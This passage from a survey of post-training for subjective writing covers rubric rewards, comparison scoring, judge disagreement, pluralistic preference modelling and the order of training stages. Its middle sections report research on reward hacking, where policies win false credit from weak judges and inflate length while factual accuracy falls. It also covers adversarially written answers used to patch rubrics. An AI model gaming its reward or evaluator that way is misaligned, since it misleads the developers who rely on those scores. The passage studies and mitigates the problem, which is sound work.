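However, the versions trained with rubrics have an advantage over the original model and the one fine-tuned without a rubric. With each new request, they also receive a rubric from a small helper model, while the other two see only the request. Seeing the criteria can raise marks a lot. When Mahmoud and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the rubrics for a set of medical questions, its average mark rose from 0.25 to 0.75 without any training. That model saw the exact criteria used to mark it, whereas Writer-R1 sees only a prediction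 of them. But WritingBench's criteria also come from a model that read the request, so the two lists could overlap a good deal. The human experts used the same criteria as the model judges, so their marks could reflect the same advantage.

### Scoring by comparison

A developer who can't put quality into words can use examples as the standard. *Tournament Style RL* uses a small, fixed set of reference answers, ranked from worst to best. During training, a judge compares each new answer with every reference, and the reward is the share of comparisons the answer wins. A letter to Anna that beats six of eight references gets 0.75, and one mistaken verdict would change that score by only 0.125. Because the references never change, a score means much the same at the end of training as at the beginning.

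On four subjective tasks and two models, this method produced better answers than existing methods, and people who compared the answers blind also preferred its answers. It presumably needs reference answers that are hard to beat, since a policy that already wins every comparison can't earn more reward by improving.

*ArenaRL* (2026) instead ranks the policy's answers to a prompt against one another. With $N$ answers and ranks starting at 0 for the best, the reward is

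$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{N-1}$$

Four letters therefore get 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The rewards still differ however good the policy gets, because some answer always comes last. But four excellent letters get the same rewards as four terrible ones, and a barely noticeable difference counts as much as an obvious one. GRPO also exaggerates small differences when it divides by the spread of the scores.

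### Training on scarce feedback

An expert has time to mark only a few stories. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested how well a model can be trained with a small number of expert judgements. They trained Qwen3-8B to write stories of about 1,000 words. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, stood in for the human expert and gave each story detailed comments and a mark out of 100.

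Training directly on the expert's marks raised the average by 39 points, but needed on the order of 100,000 marked stories. The researchers then used Qwen3-8B as the judge during training and taught it from far fewer expert judgements. They paused training periodically to collect feedback on the policy's latest stories.

| Judge used in training | Share of the 39 points recovered | Reduction in expert judgements |
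|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the expert's instructions | 8% | – |
| Qwen3-8B with a rubric based on the expert's comments | up to 35% | about 50-fold |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the expert's comments and marks | about 80% | up to 20-fold |
| The same, with more examples | 100% | 3-fold |

The rubric helped mostly in the first round, and rewriting it after that added little. Rubrics for individual prompts hardly helped, which is the opposite of the result in medicine, possibly because each medical question calls for different facts, whereas much of what makes a story good is the same for any subject.

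Fine-tuning probably worked better because examples can teach a judge preferences that a rubric leaves out. This would fit Spangher and colleagues' finding that written criteria recover only part of people's predictable preferences in creative writing. The expert's comments were still essential. When the researchers fine-tuned a judge on the marks alone, over-optimisation began within 200 steps in every round. A judge that learned from the comments without the marks did as well as one that learned from both.

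No person read the stories, so the experiment shows only how well one model's preferences can be transferred to another. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and results varied noticeably between random seeds.

### When the judge credits unmet criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two reasons a rubric reward can rise without the answers improving. The judge may credit an answer for criteria it doesn't meet, or the rubric may omit something important, so that even a perfect judge would reward a worse answer.

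To study the judge's errors, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. Three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judge's marks but were not used in training. The strong judge agreed with the majority of this panel on 92% of criteria, while the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

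Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the one weighted 3, the rate is 30%.

| Subject | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
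|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

Under the weak judge, most of the policy's apparent progress late in training was false. In medicine, the rate of false progress rose by about 25 percentage points whether the policy had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. Under the strong judge, it stayed roughly level. These rates may be too low, because they count only the cases that the panel rejected unanimously. The panel can also be wrong, although its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

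The researchers sorted 53,447 false credits into three types of error, which are easy to picture with Anna's letter:

- *Partial credit for compound criteria* (36% of cases). The rubric requires the letter to name Martin and mention his calls, and the judge credits a letter that only names him.
- *Treating implied content as stated* (35%). The rubric requires the letter to state that Martin has died, and the judge accepts "He is at peace now".
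- *Imprecise matching* (29%). The rubric requires an offer to cover Anna's work, and the judge accepts "Let me know if I can help".

The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Developers can therefore look for the same three types whichever judge they use, and can avoid some of these errors by splitting compound criteria and requiring exact statements.

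HealthBench was a separate check on the medical runs, and the model scored 0.214 on it before training. With the weak judge, its HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, although the weak judge's marks kept rising. Mahmoud and colleagues say the model lost a quarter of its gain, but by their scores the loss is about a fifth. With the strong judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

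A developer who can't afford a panel of strong judges needs another way to know when to stop training. The researchers propose a measure that uses only the policy. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and they then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap between the two probabilities narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The weak judge's scores did not indicate when this peak occurred.

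### When the rubric omits what matters

The strong judge made fewer errors, but the answers still got worse in other ways. On medical questions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model trained with the strong judge with the same model before rubric training. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged the answers without them, it preferred the earlier model on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without rubrics, from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

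| Quality | Before rubric training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9% was for avoiding errors and other faults. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or bore the reader. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778, and longer answers contained more false claims.

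A rubric for Anna's letter could easily have the same problem. If it rewards naming Martin, recalling his calls, acknowledging the illness, offering help and inviting Anna to talk, the policy learns to put all five into every letter. The result may read like a completed form, and the rubric has no criterion that lowers the score for this.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Even without rubrics, the panel had instructions to rate conciseness and to put a short, accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. Different instructions might have produced a smaller gap. On HealthBench's questions, the same model's overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the panel preferred the earlier version in 57% of the pairs with a clear winner. The researchers trained each model only once, and no person compared the answers. Still, the fall in factual correctness isn't just a preference for shorter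 answers, and all three panel members reported it.

### Repairing the reward

Using a stronger judge is the simplest remedy, and it clearly reduces false credit. It also roughly halved the fall in overall quality in medicine and reduced it by even more in science. But a stronger judge costs more to run, and it can't penalise faults that the rubric doesn't mention. Penalising those faults requires changing the reward itself.

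One option is to add an overall mark to the rubric score. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine a rubric score $s_r$, an overall mark $s_g$ and the share $s_c$ of programmed checks that the answer passes, such as a word limit:

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

Suppose a letter scores 0.75 on the rubric, passes every programmed check and gets an overall mark of 0.6. With $\alpha = 1$, its reward is 0.78. If it reads like a form letter and the overall mark drops to 0.2, the reward falls to 0.65, even though no criterion covers this flaw.

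Training with this reward raised four models' scores on a creative-writing benchmark by 2.9 to 20.4 points out of 100. Those gains are relative to the models before training, so they don't show how much the overall mark contributed, though the team's ablations suggest that each part of the reward helps. The team also reduces $\alpha$ as training goes on, so the overall mark counts least near the end, when the policy has had the most time to find gaps in the rubric.

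Two methods from October 2026 improve the rubric instead. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in it before training starts. One model writes a deliberately bad answer that still meets every criterion, a second confirms that the fault is serious, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats up to seven times. For Anna's rubric, the first model might write a letter that states the death, recalls the calls, offers to cover her work, and then complains that Martin died at a busy time for the office. The revised rubric would penalise the complaint.

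The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers where the better one was known. The repaired rubrics identified the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one step and 74.0% for the best earlier method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults instead of writing bad answers. Many of the pairs test knowledge, mathematics or code, so the results are weaker evidence about taste. On ordinary chat, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 68.5%.

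Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 real chat prompts. The smallest model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 15.6% before training, 18.2% with one-step rubrics, 22.8% with the best earlier method and 24.3% with repaired rubrics. For the most capable model, repaired rubrics beat the best earlier method by only 0.3 points. Yang and colleagues call these results indirect evidence against reward hacking, since they didn't measure false credit or omissions during training. A judge without rubrics also preferred the trained models more often than the originals, even when the models were trained with one-step rubrics. This complicates Mahmoud and colleagues' finding, because it suggests that rubric training doesn't always make answers worse overall.

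Even a good rubric can become less useful as the policy improves. Once all of the policy's letters name Martin, the criterion for naming him adds the same amount to every reward, so the policy learns nothing from it under GRPO. *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces such criteria during training and keeps the rest. GPT-5.4 compares the policy's eight latest answers to a prompt and writes up to three new criteria about differences that the rubric doesn't yet cover.

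The team tested this on video scripts. In one case, all eight scripts contained everything the user had requested, so the criterion that covered those requests no longer distinguished them. The new criterion was whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script kept full marks, while another got none because it revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure but left the supernatural events unexplained.

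Training with fixed rubrics raised the model's average score on new scripts from 63.7 to 72.0 out of 100. Replacing criteria during training raised it to 74.0 when the new criteria rewarded good qualities, and to 75.8 when they targeted faults in the model's current answers. This advantage fits Mahmoud and colleagues' diagnosis that rubrics contain too few penalties. Revising criteria during training doesn't always help, since the team's adaptations of two earlier methods that do so did slightly worse than fixed rubrics.

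GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the scripts, which could have favoured the method. But Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the method's scripts. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts blind, and the majority preferred the one produced with changing rubrics in 38 pairs and the one produced with fixed rubrics in 13. This is a small test, and the students aren't professional scriptwriters. On WritingBench, which covers more kinds of writing, Tian and colleagues found a much smaller difference, 8.34 out of 10 compared with 8.26.

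## When the judges disagree

Most of the methods described so far turn several judges' opinions into one choice, one score or one rubric. This does little harm when the judges agree, or when the one who disagrees has made a mistake. On a subjective task, judges may disagree without any of them being mistaken, so a developer needs to know how much they disagree, and why, before deciding what to train on.

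### Agreement beyond chance

The share of cases on which two judges agree is easy to calculate, but it overstates their agreement, because two people answering at random would sometimes agree too. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance alone would produce. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose two judges sort 100 condolence letters into tactful and tactless:

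| | Second judge: tactful | Second judge: tactless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge: tactful | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| First judge: tactless | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 70 letters, so $p_o$ is 0.7. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would say "tactful" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of letters and "tactless" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12%, so $p_e$ is 0.54. Kappa is therefore 0.16/0.46, or about 0.35, well below the raw agreement of 0.7.

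Values like this are common for subjective labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reports kappas for people who labelled short texts, mostly in African languages. For emotions, kappa ranged from 0.20 in Swahili to 0.63 in Kinyarwanda. For hate speech, it ranged from 0.28 in English to 0.79 in Kinyarwanda. In the English hate-speech data, all the judges agreed on 75% of the posts, but most of that agreement could have come from chance, because about nine posts in ten weren't hateful. Since chance agreement depends on the mix of labels, kappas from datasets with different mixes aren't strictly comparable.

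Judges of chatbot answers don't agree any more closely. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The kappa was 0.27 for MultiPref, a collection of 10,000 comparisons, and 0.39 for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings before filtering.

### Carelessness, ambiguity and values

Kappa measures how much judges disagree, but not why. Zhang and colleagues sorted a sample of disputed pairs by cause, allowing several causes for each pair. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2 respectively, length played a part in 38% and 44% of the sampled disputes, vague requests in 20% and 22%, aesthetic taste in 14% and 22%, and errors in the answers, which some judges may have missed, in 14% and 24%. The researchers disagreed about some of the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

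A developer can catch careless judges by including test questions with obvious answers or by showing a judge the same pair twice. Somebody who clicks at random will get test questions wrong and judge the repeated pair inconsistently. Asking for a written reason also helps, since a judge who misread the request will often reveal it.

If the request is ambiguous, supplying the missing fact, such as whether Anna goes to church, should remove most of the disagreement. It doesn't help when the meaning is already clear. Khurana and colleagues give the example of "I hate boomers", which everyone understands but only some people consider hate speech.

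Disagreement that remains after both checks probably reflects different tastes or values, especially if it follows differences between the judges. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) used chi-squared tests to check whether ratings differed between groups by more than chance would explain. On a scale from 1 to 5, men rated the offensiveness of a set of comments at 1.77 on average and women at 1.58, and age made a bigger difference. But a judge's group poorly predicts any single rating. One comment mocking women's studies got a 5 from younger judges and a 1 from most judges over 50, though one judge in their early fifties also gave it a 5.

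Judges' reasons can reveal more about a disagreement than their age or sex does. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) group judgements by the values expressed in the written explanations, such as compassion or respect for the law. Two people of the same age can then fall into different groups, and a person's group can change from one question to the next.

### Experts who disagree with themselves

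Checking whether judges repeat their verdicts assumes that a careful judge has a stable opinion. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* gives some reason to doubt that. In the study, nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers then had a small Llama model predict each expert's scores, and counted only exact matches as correct.

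Without any information about the expert, the model matched one expert's scores 34% of the time and another's 2%. After fine-tuning on a few of each expert's own scores, its accuracy ranged from 22% to 46%. Some qualities were also much harder to predict than others. When the researchers edited the model directly, average accuracy was 36% for technical validity and 4% for innovativeness. They suggest that a reader can judge technical validity from the proposal itself, whereas judging innovativeness requires outside knowledge and a value judgement. But judging market size surely requires outside knowledge too, and accuracy there was 34%.

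When the researchers added an expert's stated criteria to a description of that expert's background, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts and rose for only one. The experts may rely on knowledge they can't put into words. They also wrote the criteria after scoring the proposals, so some of the criteria may be rationalisations.

About three months later, the experts rescored some of the proposals. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one. These percentages are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been as small as eight scores. But if the share that stayed the same is roughly right, a model that reproduced an expert's first scores exactly would match the second set little more than a third of the time. Developers should therefore measure how often judges agree with themselves before faulting a model for disagreeing with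 them.

### What pooling does

Now suppose that the judges are careful and consistent, and that 60% of them prefer letter A to letter B. As in the earlier six-to-four example, a reward model trained on all their choices will put A ahead by only $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. But if the policy starts out writing each letter half the time, the odds of A after training are

$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = e^{\ln(1.5)/\beta} = 1.5^{\,1/\beta}$$

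where $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds are about 58 to 1, so the policy writes A 98% of the time. Two judges in five prefer B, but users will almost never see it. This is one way that answers grow alike after preference training.

With $\beta = 1$, the policy would write A exactly 60% of the time. But it would also reproduce the judges' errors. If one judge in ten carelessly picks a tactless letter over a good one, a policy with $\beta = 1$ that starts out equally likely to write either letter will write the tactless one one time in ten. A low $\beta$ suppresses such mistakes, but it also suppresses the minority's legitimate preferences.

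Pooling also loses information about how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users have well-off parents and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students from low-income families. For the poorer minority, knowing about the grant could decide whether they can afford college.

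Suppose that 80 students in 100 each lose 1 point of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20 each gain 20. Mentioning the grant then brings an average benefit of 3.2 points. But in a comparison each student picks one answer, so leaving the grant out wins by 80 to 20. The vote would be the same if the 20 poorer students gained only half a point each, and then leaving it out would be right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can recover average benefit from such comparisons alone, no matter how many there are.

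A pooled reward model instead learns to rank options by *Borda count*, an old voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against all the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often. Borda count gives judges a reason to vote dishonestly. A judge who wants the warm letter to win can lower the average of its main rival, the frank letter, by always voting against it, even when the judge likes the other letter less.

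Ratings record strength of feeling better than choices do, even though judges use the scale differently. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Modelling judges separately or in groups

Training a separate model for each judge, an alternative to pooling, preserves everyone's view but gives each model less data to learn from. Belay and colleagues instead calculated how often each pair of judges agreed, grouped similar judges into clusters (usually three), and trained one classifier per cluster. They tested this on 15 datasets of emotion, sentiment and hate speech. The results below are their average scores on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives rare and common labels equal weight and has a maximum of 100.

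| Classifiers trained on | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| The majority's labels | 53 |
| Each judge's labels, then a vote | 52 |
| Each cluster's labels, then a vote | 61 |

Clustering beat training a separate model for each judge on 11 of the 15 datasets, partly because some judges had labelled far fewer texts than others. In the Nigerian Pidgin data, one judge had labelled 7,982 texts and another only 676, too few to train a good model.

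The advantage over majority labels is less certain. On two of the datasets, the majority-label classifier scored 23.5 and 26.5, almost exactly what it would have scored by always giving the most common label, so it had probably failed to learn anything. Belay and colleagues also compared the final predictions with the majority's labels, so the test shows that clusters help to predict the majority's view, but not whether the minority's view survives.

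Reward models can use clusters too. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the usual approach is to group judges by demographics or apparent preferences and fit a reward model to each group. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does this for single countries, and discards the comparisons on which a general reward model already matches the choices of the country's judges. But with three reward models, someone still has to decide which one should score Anna's letter. A new user has no labels to base that choice on, and Parappan and Henao note that models of individual judges generalise poorly to people outside the training data.

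### Predicting a spread of rewards

A reward model can also predict how much opinions of an answer vary. In one version of *distributional preference learning*, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model gives each answer a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

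where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the frank letter has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 2.0, because some readers love it and others hate it, while the brief letter has 0.6 and 0.3. The frank letter wins 58% of comparisons. But a developer who wants to avoid hurting anyone can compare the scores that each letter would get from its least sympathetic tenth of readers. The frank letter's score there is −1.6 and the brief one's is 0.2, so the brief letter is safer.

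To test this kind of caution, Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on data in which half the judgments favored the more helpful answer and half the less harmful one, with no record of which criterion had been used. They then gave the models pairs of answers to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into causing harm. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A distributional model did so 32% of the time when it used average scores, but only 13% when it used a very low percentile. With the low percentile, it judged helpfulness correctly 66% of the time, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

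Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on real disagreements. They measured how often a reward model could identify which of two pairs of answers had divided the judges, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary reward models scored between 40% and 49%, worse than guessing. The team's distributional models scored a modest 58% to 65%. The one that best identified division was slightly worse than an ordinary model at predicting which answer judges preferred (65.9% compared with 68.3%). Even with a perfect estimate of the spread, the developer would still have to decide how cautious the policy should be.

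### Protecting the worst-served group

Another approach is to train for whichever group the policy serves worst. If $r_g$ is the reward model for group $g$, the objective becomes

$$\max_\pi \; \min_g \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_g(x,y)]$$

*Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) names MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization as training methods that prioritise the group with the lowest score. Suppose 90% of readers give the warm letter 9 and the brief one 7, while the other 10% give them 2 and 6. The warm letter has the higher average, 8.3 against 6.9, but these methods favour the brief one because its lowest group score is 6 rather than 2. Choosing the brief letter lowers the score by 2 points for 90% of readers and raises it by 4 for the other 10%.

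A developer faces a similar trade-off when deciding whose opinions to pay for. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated each age group's average ratings by combining a language model's guesses with a small number of human ratings. The model was least accurate for people over 50, so they collected more of the human ratings from that group. For ratings of politeness, this cut the group's error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.2, but the average error across all age groups rose from 6.4 to 7.1.

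The result also depends on the choice of groups. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that averages over broad groups can hide real differences between subgroups, while very narrow groups contain too few people and encourage unsupported assumptions about their members.

### Personalising, or showing several views

The smallest possible group is one person. No user supplies enough data to train a whole reward model, so methods usually share most of it. One way is to learn a few common scores, such as warmth and brevity, and estimate only each user's weights:

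$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\, r_k(x,y)$$

The two editors who ranked the warm and brief letters differently would fit this formula exactly, because they differed only in their weights. A handful of choices can be enough to estimate such weights. But personalisation requires storing personal data, and it may lead a model to tell people only what they like to hear. With the condolence letter, it could also serve the wrong person, since the user is the sender and the letter has to suit Anna.

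A model can also give several views in one answer, which researchers call *Overton pluralism*, after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable opinions. This suits a question about a moral controversy and doesn't require knowing anything about the user. But Khurana and colleagues warn that listing every perspective can overload the reader, and it isn't obvious how rare a view has to be before the model may leave it out. A single letter to Anna has to either include a prayer or omit it, so the model could offer the sender two drafts or ask whether Anna is religious.

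### PRISM and Community Alignment

All these methods need data that record who made each choice, which most collections of comparisons leave out. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries. The participants described themselves and their values in a survey, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, many on controversial subjects. At the start of each conversation, up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a number from 1 to 100. The ratings therefore record how strongly participants felt about the answers as well as how they ranked them.

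The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than overall, and one Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa. When Americans saw the most popular model beside three others, they chose it 45% of the time, which is well above the 25% expected by chance but short of a majority.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everybody. Compared with representative panels, panels of 100 white Americans tended to choose models that suited the population as a whole slightly better but suited non-white Americans worse. A developer looking only at the average would have missed the worse result for non-white Americans. PRISM is limited to English-speaking crowd workers, and because they each chose their own topics, differences in taste are hard to separate from differences in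 subject.

The second dataset addresses a problem that better recruitment can't solve. If none of the available answers expresses a judge's values, the judge's choice can't reveal them. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give an example similar to Anna's letter. One group of users who mention a loss wants an answer that affirms their faith, and another wants a secular one. If the model almost always writes secular answers, few comparisons will show that the groups differ.

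The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between answers that leaned towards different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Their preferences varied widely within every country. The English answers of 21 language models clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. When a model wrote four separate answers to the same prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time.

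To fix this, the team prompted one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", and the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They then used PRISM's prompts to train Llama models towards each type of value. When they trained on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, the trained versions beat the untrained ones only about half the time, no better than chance. The trained versions won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons when the team used the varied answers from one model instead. GPT-4o both labelled the training data and judged the results, so these figures show that the models learned what GPT-4o labels as traditional values, and a traditional reader might label the answers differently.

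The team used the same technique to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt. The median participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, which provides more data on each person for personalisation.

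### Mirroring users or following a published standard

Better data would let a model reproduce its users' spread of opinion quite closely, but people disagree about whether it should. Supporters argue that training a model towards one answer imposes somebody's taste on everyone, usually the majority's or the developer's, without disclosing it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* says the field starts by treating disagreement as part of the target instead of as noise. It adds that anyone who claims to have done this should state whose preferences count as success.

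The argument against this is that some preferences don't deserve to be copied. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) accepts the criticism of training towards a single target, but argues that developers should put a set of non-negotiable requirements first, even though this rules out many preferences people really hold. Kirk and colleagues, who collected PRISM to widen participation, also acknowledge that people's preferences can conflict with their own interests or those of others.

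A company can instead publish the standard its models should follow. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, according to Nolan's *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (2026). Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude and aims to make its other guidance and training consistent with it, but admits that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. OpenAI has published a comparable document, the Model Spec, since 2024. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that publishing it gives more people something concrete to examine, question and improve.

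A published standard has an advantage over a pooled reward model, whose values nobody can read, but publishing it doesn't make it representative. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Yuval Shany credits the constitution with a meaningful contribution to transparency and accountability. He also observes that it generally puts Anthropic's interests ahead of those of users. He notes that many parts set out broad principles instead of clear rules, so two judges applying them to the same answer could still disagree.

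A published standard can also require a model to represent different opinions. One of the 2025 Model Spec's rules, as listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, is to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. The two approaches therefore conflict mainly over which preferences a model should refuse to follow. For Anna's letter, a standard could forbid the model to invent memories of Martin and still let the sender choose between warmth and frankness.

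## The order in which laboratories run the stages

A language model has to learn to do arithmetic, write code and follow instructions, as well as develop taste. Developers teach these skills in stages, and each stage starts from the model the previous one produced, so the order affects which skills the final model keeps.

### Why the order matters

SFT usually comes first because reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already writes. If all 16 of a base model's attempts at Anna's letter are equally useless, the model learns nothing from GRPO. After SFT, most attempts are letters, and some are better than others.

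A later stage can also damage what an earlier one taught, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. When Yang and colleagues trained NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2, they found that reinforcement learning on instructions a program can check, such as keeping an answer under 200 words, could lower the model's scores on Arena-Hard's open-ended prompts. Training on other checkable tasks often shortened the model's written reasoning, which could make it worse at mathematics.

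Training on all tasks at once might avoid harming earlier skills, but two NVIDIA teams reached different conclusions. Yang and colleagues trained mostly on one kind of task at a time and report that such stages rarely harm earlier skills. The Nemotron 3 Super team, working with a larger model, found that training on one kind of task caused severe losses on others, while training on 21 kinds together gave steady gains. The models and tasks differ, so both teams may be right about their own case. Yang and colleagues don't think any order is best in every case, and they used a different one for their previous model.

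### The main recipes

*Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how developers' recipes have changed since 2022. Lambert and Timbers both worked on post-training at Ai2, the research institute that made Tülu 3 and its successor Olmo 3. The table combines their survey with the developers' own accounts.

| Model | Developer and year | Order of stages | Where the developer trains subjective quality |
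|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | OpenAI, 2022 | SFT, reward model, reinforcement learning | In every stage |
| Llama 3 | Meta, 2024 | Six rounds of filtering, SFT and DPO | In every round |
| Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 | Ai2, 2024 and 2025 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Mostly in SFT and DPO |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi, 2026 | SFT, separate specialists, distillation | Rubric rewards before the merger |
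| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek, 2026 | Separate specialists, distillation | Rubric rewards before the merger |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, 2026 | SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agents and general tasks, then distillation | In the general stage |
| Nemotron 3 Super | NVIDIA, 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning on many tasks, software engineering, RLHF | During the many-task stage and again at the end |
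| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | NVIDIA, 2026 | SFT, instruction following, mixed tasks, distillation, RLHF, long documents, coding | In distillation and RLHF |

### From one pass to repeated rounds

InstructGPT's training against the reward model came last, so the judges' preferences had the final influence on the model.

Meta trained Llama 2 with several rounds of RLHF, using one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It also trained Llama 3 in rounds, but dropped reinforcement learning and used the reward model only to select answers. In each round, the model generated several answers to every prompt, and the reward model picked the best. Meta fine-tuned on the selected answers, then trained on preference pairs with DPO. The best models from one round generated the answers for the next.

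For Anna's letter, the model might write ten versions, and the highest-scoring one would become an exemplar. In the next round, the improved model would write ten more. This falls between offline and online training, because the model writes new answers for each round but not during it. Lanchantin and colleagues gained so much from fresh answers that repeating the rounds may matter as much as choosing DPO.

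Ai2 wanted Tülu 3 to match Llama 3's results with a much simpler procedure. It ran SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term the Tülu 3 paper introduced. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, a recorded conversation about the survey, Lambert says a big reason for having only three clear stages was that Ai2 couldn't expand its organisation as Meta could.

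In the three-stage order, most of the training in taste happens before the last stage. A reward for correct arithmetic in that last stage doesn't favour a kind letter over a cold one, so a developer has to check afterwards that the writing hasn't got worse. But the order does seem to help reinforcement learning. When Ai2 trained Olmo 3, reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after SFT.

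*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com, explains that DPO comes before reinforcement learning because it converges quickly and can remove bad answers early with little compute. JD.com ran DPO for 1,000 steps on pairs that contrasted good answers with ones it had rejected while preparing the SFT data. It mainly chose rejected answers that invented facts or ignored instructions, so this training teaches a model to avoid mistakes more than it teaches taste.

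### Specialists merged into one model

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and made large-scale reinforcement learning on checkable tasks the main part of the training recipe. Developers then wanted to train on more kinds of task. According to Lambert and Timbers, training on mathematics, code and agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) in a single run eventually improves one at the expense of another. Training a separate specialist model for each area avoids this, and different teams can train the specialists in parallel.

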